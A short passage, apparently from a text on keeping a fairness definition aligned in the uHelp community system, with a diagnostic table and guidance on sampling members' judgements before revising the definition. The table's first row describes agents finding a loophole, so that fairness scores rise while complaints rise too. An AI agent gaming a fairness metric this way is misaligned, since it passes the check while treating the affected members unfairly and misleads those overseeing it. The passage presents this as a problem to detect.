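| Fairness scores and complaints both rise | Agents have found a loophole | The behaviour with the highest scores |
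| Most complaints come from one group | Too few of its members gave judgements | Errors for each group separately |
| Staff often overrule the definition | A relevant fact is missing | The reasons they gave |

Nobody has yet worked out how much misalignment should trigger a revision, a question Ajmeri and colleagues list as open. uHelp could ask members to judge 50 recent cases every few months and compare the result with the original score. With so few cases, a fall from 85% to 80% could easily be chance, but a fall to 60% probably wouldn't be. Revising the definition after every complaint would cause trouble, because members can't plan their offers and requests around a meaning of fairness that changes every week.
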